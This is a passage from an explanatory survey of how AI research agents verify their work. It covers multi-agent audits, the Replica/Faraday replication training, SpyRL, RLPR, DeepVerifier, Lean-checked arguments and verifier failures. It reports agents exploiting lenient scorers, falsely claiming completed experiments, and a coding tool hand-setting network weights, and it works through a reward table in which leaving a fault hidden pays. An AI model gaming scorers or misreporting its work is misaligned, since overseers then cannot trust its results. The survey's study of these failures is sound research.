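Agents can also check each other's work. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research system that chose its own problems in three runs, without human help after launch. Before each search, one agent wrote a verifier for the problem, and a program tested the verifier on cases with known results. A second agent checked that the published record was current and tried to make the verifier accept invalid solutions. After the search, a third agent, which had never seen the verifier, wrote its own program to check the result.

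In one run, the second agent rejected a task because the record cited in it was out of date. Without that check, the system could have claimed an advance for beating a result that others had already beaten. All three runs tied the published record, and the system reported them as ties.

The same checks missed a basic mistake in one run, where the scoring was reversed and worse solutions earned higher scores. One possible reason is that the checks mostly tested whether the verifier computed the right value and rejected invalid solutions. A verifier can pass both tests even when the system rewards worse solutions.

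These runs also had an advantage over most experiments because the system chose problems where a program can check a proposed answer exactly, such as finding a smaller sorting network. Even so, in Ganesan's wider set of projects, agents exploited lenient scorers four times, usually within a single round of the search. An audit that works on such problems is therefore limited evidence of how well agents check their work when no exact verifier exists.

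### Which failure is most common

Lenient checking was the most common failure in the only study that counted it, but the study's categories overlap. Of the 58 runs with lenient checking, 33 also had insufficient backtracking. The study's definition of lenient checking also includes accepting a result despite contrary evidence. Some of those cases are better classed as problems that the agent noticed but didn't fix, so at most 58 runs had checks that were too weak or too narrow.

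Purely performative checks are harder to count, because a false statement in an agent's paper can come from either a performative check or a lenient one that the agent believed. Fable falsely claimed that all its experiments were complete, but it had run a program that seemed to confirm the claim. The 68 papers with false claims of completed work may include both kinds of check. Reversing the output of the agents' checks could distinguish the two, but none of these studies did that.

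The balance also depends on who does the checking. When agents designed their own checks, the usual problem was that the checks tested too little. In the shadow evaluations, a separate reviewer made much of the right criticism, but the agents' main failure was to respond by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. A stronger reviewer would help with the first problem but might change little about the second.

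In a reply to Greenblatt, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, separated two problems with handing safety research to AI. A model may try harder to appear successful than to succeed, or it may try in earnest and still make mistakes. Dai suggested that the second could be more serious, because people can notice the first even on fairly easy tasks.

The results from *Into the Unknown* are consistent with this concern. The three agents with at least one paper that passed on integrity claimed work they hadn't done in 7 of 45 papers, compared with 61 of 90 for the other six. But Astra, the most honest by this measure, missed the required scientific targets in 9 of its 15 papers, as many as Fable 5.

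## Training models to check work that has no answer key

Developers can train models directly on open-ended work instead of relying on checking habits to carry over from mathematics. The methods that taught models to judge mathematical work based their rewards on answer keys, reference solutions or human scores, so the reward for a new experiment has to come from somewhere else.

### Replicating published papers

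In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) turned 100 published papers into Replica, a set of 310 tasks. Each paper describes both an experiment and its result, so for each task they removed one results figure and gave an agent an hour and a seventh of a GPU to run the experiment and redraw the figure. If the full experiment would take too long, the agent has to design a smaller version that still tests the same claim.

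Two language models produce the reward. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, so that the rubric focuses on the paper's claim rather than details such as axis ranges. GPT-5.5 then has ten minutes to inspect the finished work. It receives the original figure, the agent's code and a full record of the run, and it can rerun the code. It scores the work from 0 to 1 on similarity to the original figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the method, effort and integrity. The reward is the average of these five scores over three separate gradings.

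Access to the code and the record is important. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent's summary can differ from what it ran, so a reward computed from the summary can credit work the agent never did.

Falck and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 242 of the tasks and named the result Faraday. Faraday decides which experiments to run and what to do with the output, and uses GPT-5.5 as a tool for the coding. During training, the grader also estimated how much each turn had contributed, and turns that contributed more received more of the credit. When the team gave every turn equal credit instead, training collapsed after about 50 steps.

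Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks it had trained on and on 60% of the 68 test tasks, which came from papers applying AI to other sciences. Its average score on the test tasks was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Untrained Qwen with the same tools was the weakest agent in the comparison, so the training helped. Better instructions didn't have the same effect, since GPT-5.5 hardly improved after 24 rounds of automatic prompt revision.

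On the training tasks, Faraday scored higher than Claude on effort, support for the claim and similarity to the figure, but only matched it on integrity and faithfulness to the method. Faraday's higher score therefore doesn't show that it checks its work more.

Some runs show good checking. In one, a network failed to train, and the coding tool began setting the network's weights by hand. Faraday stopped this and found a training method that worked. In another, Faraday repeated each measurement five times and reported the spread, while the best GPT-5.5 run measured everything once. But the team picked these examples from the runs where Faraday had its largest leads, and gives no count of checks or corrected errors before and after training.

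The grader is also an imperfect guide to quality. On tasks where it disagreed most with a simpler grader, its rankings had a correlation of 0.19 with those of human experts (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). The experts' rankings had a correlation of only 0.30 with each other. In a second study, experts ranked Faraday above both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, but the grader had already put Faraday far ahead in all of these cases.

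Such a reward can even discourage checking. Suppose a fault in the agent's code makes the result look more like the paper's. With invented scores, the agent could end up with any of these rewards:

| What happens | Figure | Claim | Method | Effort | Integrity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fault stays and the grader misses it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.84 |
| The fault stays and the grader finds it | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
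| The agent fixes the fault and gets a weaker result | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.78 |

With these numbers, fixing the fault raises the agent's average score only if the grader would find it more than a quarter of the time. The actual rubrics reduce the problem by giving credit to agents that report a claim they couldn't reproduce. But the grader's ability to find faults still limits what the training can teach. Similarly, the verifier in the train puzzles rewarded lists that it couldn't distinguish from rules.

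Replication also differs from new research because the agent knows from the paper what result to expect. It has reason to look for a fault when its result contradicts the paper, but may not recheck a result that agrees. The team chose well-regarded papers and so mostly avoided results that don't replicate. It acknowledges that a larger collection would need graders that recognize such results and agents that report them honestly.

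In a further test, Claude Opus 4.8 created 20 altered tasks from ten papers, and Faraday outscored GPT-5.5 on 19 of them. In half of these tasks, the altered paper's claim differed from the original's and was usually its opposite. For example, one altered paper claimed that a correction step in a well-known training algorithm is unnecessary. If the original paper was right, a careful experiment should contradict the altered one. A high score could then mean either that Faraday reported the contradiction honestly or that it produced evidence for a false claim. The team never compared the grader with human judgment on these tasks.

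### Turning an open task into a game

Trainers can also add a checkable answer to a task that doesn't have one. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this with SpyRL, a game in which the same model plays all five players. In the summarizing version, four players receive a complete document, and the fifth, the spy, receives a copy with 20% of the text masked. Each player writes a summary, reads the others' summaries and votes on who the spy is. The game's program has a record of which player is the spy, so it can mark every vote right or wrong, even though no program can determine which summary is best.

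The votes also determine the rewards for writing. With the method's two adjustable weights set to 1, the formulas are:

gap = spy's votes − average votes of the other four

spy's reward = −gap

another player's reward = gap ÷ 4 − (own votes − average votes of the other four)

If the spy gets three votes and one other player gets two, the four non-spies average 0.5 votes, 2.5 fewer than the spy. The spy's reward is −2.5, the player with two votes gets −0.875, and the remaining three get +1.125 each. A player who writes a poor summary therefore loses reward even if they had the whole document. Training then corrects for the spy's built-in disadvantage.

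With GPT-4o as the judge, the trained Qwen3-8B beat the untrained version in about 75% of comparisons on summaries and 77% on creative writing. Human judges also preferred the stories of a trained 4B model. Using GPT-4o as a rubric grader during training worked about as well as the game but cost about $900 more.

The method worked better when the voters were trained too. When Wang and colleagues trained only the writer in a mathematics version, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on Math500 rose from 68.2% to 72.3%. When they alternated between training the writer and the voters, it reached 79.5%. Fixed voters evidently become less useful as the work they check improves.

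Training on the mathematics version made the model slightly worse at writing. It beat its untrained counterpart in 41% of comparisons on creative writing and 42 to 46% on summaries.

The team didn't try the game on experiments, but it could be adapted. Five agents could each build the film review classifier, with the copied test reviews in only one agent's training file, and the others would earn a reward for identifying that agent. They might learn to look for leaks, or just to suspect whoever reports the highest accuracy. If all five agents downloaded the same contaminated collection, none would stand out.

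### Using the model's own probabilities

RLPR, an earlier method, removes the verifier but still needs a reference answer. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, have the model write out its reasoning and an answer, then replace its answer with the reference answer. They measure the probability that the model gives to each token of the reference answer:

reward = average probability with the reasoning − average probability without it

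If the average probability is 0.30 without the reasoning and 0.75 with it, the reward is 0.45. Negative differences count as zero. This method helps with answers in ordinary language, where a program may reject a right answer because of its wording. The team averages the probabilities because multiplying them would give a single unexpected word too much weight. If the first of three probabilities rises from 0.01 to 0.05 and the others stay at 0.7 and 0.9, the product increases fivefold, but the average only rises from 0.54 to 0.55.

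RLPR training on questions outside mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four general benchmarks from 44.9% to 56.1%. Training with a rule-based verifier instead raised it to 54.7%.

RLPR's reward rises whenever the reasoning makes the reference answer more likely, even if the reasoning is unsound. In the leaked-review example, someone would have to know the true figure of 79% before RLPR could be used to reward reasoning that leads to it. RLPR therefore extends training to more kinds of questions with known answers, but it can't score an experiment whose result is unknown.

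### Asking small questions about a finished answer

Checking can also improve while a model is in use, without further training. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) built DeepVerifier for agents that research questions on the web. They compared failed runs with human solutions, sorted the 555 errors they collected into 13 types, and based their rubric on those types. Problems with finding sources were the most common.

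DeepVerifier summarizes an agent's run and flags behavior that matches a known type of error. It then writes up to three questions that outside evidence can settle, such as whether a source supports a claim. A second agent looks up the answers, and a judge scores the first agent's answer from 1 to 4. If the score is 1 or 2, the first agent gets feedback and tries again.

The team tested the checker on 90 answers, and its percentages imply that 42 of them were wrong:

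| Checker | Wrong answers rejected (of 42) | Right answers rejected (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepVerifier | 30 | 10 |
| Without looking up evidence | 6 | 0 |
| Without splitting the check into small questions | 20 | 3 |

Without outside evidence, the checker caught obvious failures but accepted most wrong answers. Without the small questions, it tended to redo the whole task and repeat the original agent's mistakes.

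An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 52% on GAIA, a set of research questions with short answers. Its score peaked at about 60% after four rounds of feedback from DeepVerifier and had slipped to about 59% after ten. The agent corrected most of the fixable errors in the early rounds, but DeepVerifier continued to reject some right answers, which the agent then sometimes changed to wrong ones.

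Wan and colleagues also trained a model to check work, but by imitation instead of reward. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 4,646 examples from checks that had reached the right verdict, which they needed an answer key to identify. Ten rounds of feedback then raised the model's accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 2.6 points for a similar model that hadn't seen these examples.

The approach partly suits the leaked reviews, because "does any test review also appear in the training file?" is a small question with a definite answer. But DeepVerifier's list of errors comes from web research, and a model using such a list would have no reason to check for overlapping data files. A version for experimental work would need its own list, and the model could still miss faults that aren't on it.

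### Writing the argument as a proof

Proof assistants are the most reliable checkers in mathematics, and *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) uses one to check scientific arguments. In its harness, which involves no training, an agent turns a question into a mathematical model, lists the model's assumptions, and proves its answer in Lean 4. A human researcher reads only the assumptions and the conclusion, and can send them back.

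They tried it on four tasks:

- predicting the color of the next ball drawn from a box
- estimating the fish populations in a lake
- deciding when to add salt to water so that it boils soonest
- predicting when a cup of coffee will have cooled to 60 °C

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each solved all four with an accepted proof. The proofs had 115 to 428 lines, and the human had to read 16 to 97 of them. Some took many attempts. Sonnet's fish proof went through Lean 43 times and through human review six times.

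An accepted proof shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. It doesn't show that the assumptions or the data are correct. In the ball task, the first ten balls from a box of 50 are all black, and in similar boxes the share of black balls averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A common way to model this gives:

chance that the next ball is black = (a + 10) ÷ (a + b + 10)

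If the drawn balls stay out of the box and the number of black balls follows a beta-binomial distribution, a = 21.3 and b = 7.1, and the chance is 81.5%. If each ball goes back into the box and the share of black balls follows a beta distribution, a = 13.3 and b = 4.4, and the chance is 84.0%. Lean would accept a correct derivation of either figure because it can't check whether the balls were put back.

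The leaked reviews would cause the same problem. A proof could start from the count of 3,880 correct labels, assume that all the test reviews are new to the classifier, and correctly derive an estimate of 97%. The method would still help, because the false assumption would appear in a short list that a human has to approve. But the human would need to doubt the assumption and have someone compare the files. Four textbook-style problems are little evidence of how often people would do this.

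Lean also handles only deduction, whereas scientists often infer a general theory from a limited number of observations. Medvedev and colleagues explain that this kind of inference can be proved only with extra assumptions, such as a probability model, and that a human has to judge those too.

### Simulated laboratories with a hidden truth

A simulation can provide an answer key while still making the agent choose its own experiments. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) introduces 27 families of such environments, from weighing puzzles to simulated chemistry. The agent runs experiments within a budget and commits to an answer, which a program compares with the hidden truth.

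To stop agents from earning rewards through shortcuts, Lorup tests each difficulty level with scripted players on 64 practice problems. An ideal solver must succeed on at least 75%. The best strategy without real deduction may succeed on at most 25%, and specific shortcuts on at most 35%.

In a separate study with two other families of simulated laboratories, reinforcement learning raised a 9B model's success on unseen replication problems from 22.1% to 72.1%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached at most 44.6% under the same limits on output length. But the result comes from a single training run, and the skill may be fairly narrow. On a broader test of laboratory data analysis, Flash scored 84.9% with a larger output limit, and the trained model scored 60.5%.

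Simulated tasks can have faulty answer keys too. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes tasks whose reference solution and verifier derived the answer in the same way and shared a mistake, so the verifier rejected every correct answer. This was the main reason that tasks wrongly appeared unsolvable. Training on such a task would penalize correct work. The remedy was to check the expected answer independently by substituting it back into the original problem. The separate tester in the finite element study served a similar purpose.

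### When a proven verifier misleads

A verifier that works well on one kind of task can fail on another without visible warning. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) trained models to answer questions about images. For each question, the model wrote four responses, and a Gemini model scored them without an answer key. Training then made the highest-scoring response more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely.

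Lin used the same recipe on two benchmarks, MathVista (mathematics with images) and MMMU (college-level questions in 30 subjects). These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Benchmark and training signal | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista, one model and verifier | +9.6 | +8.0 |
| MMMU, the same model and verifier | +3.8 | −0.8 |
| MMMU, average of six pairs | +3.5 | −1.4 |
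| MMMU, average with filtered verdicts | +5.9 | +1.0 |
| MMMU, average with correct verdicts | +6.7 | +0.8 |

A developer who looked only at the training questions would have seen an improvement on both benchmarks.

The evidence that training on MMMU did harm is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. There are only 200 new questions, so a drop of 0.8 points amounts to fewer than two questions. One of the six pairs also accounts for more than half of the total loss.

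The last row of the table shows that the verifier wasn't the only problem. Even with correct verdicts, the model gained just 0.8 points on new questions, so what it learned from the training questions hardly carried over. Lin separates the two causes by treating each training update as a direction. An update is certain to point in a helpful direction for new questions if:

angle between the verifier's update and the correct update + angle between the correct update and the one that new questions require < 90°

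For the MathVista pair, the angles were 40.5° and 38.7°, for a total of about 79°. For one MMMU pair, the second angle alone was 72°, so the verifier's errors could add at most 18° before the guarantee failed. The verifier's update was about 97° away from the helpful direction, so it pointed slightly the wrong way.

Lin's filter keeps a training example only if the verifier is at least 90% confident in the preferred response. On new questions, filtered training beat unfiltered training for all six pairs, but its average gain over no training was only about 1 point.

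A grader that works well on machine-learning papers therefore needs a new test before anyone uses it to train agents in chemistry or biology. That test is harder to run than Lin's. Lin could detect the failure because the new questions had known answers, but a developer training agents on open-ended experiments may see only the rising reward.

### Errors in a model's own new experiments

The results for Replica, SpyRL, RLPR and DeepVerifier don't show whether a trained model finds more of the errors in its own new experiments. Faraday runs real experiments, but its scores combine checking with planning, effort and presentation. SpyRL and RLPR trained models on writing and question answering, and DeepVerifier checked answers from web research. Lorup's simulations come closer to showing this because the truth is known, but as in mathematics, a higher success rate may only mean that the model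 makes fewer mistakes to begin with.

Faraday and the untrained Qwen3.6-27B would be a good pair for measuring this, since they use the same tools and differ only in training. An experimenter could give both models new research questions and plant faults, such as copied test data, in some of the code that the coding tool returns. The experimenter could then measure how many planted faults each model finds and corrects, and how often each raises a false alarm when the code is sound.
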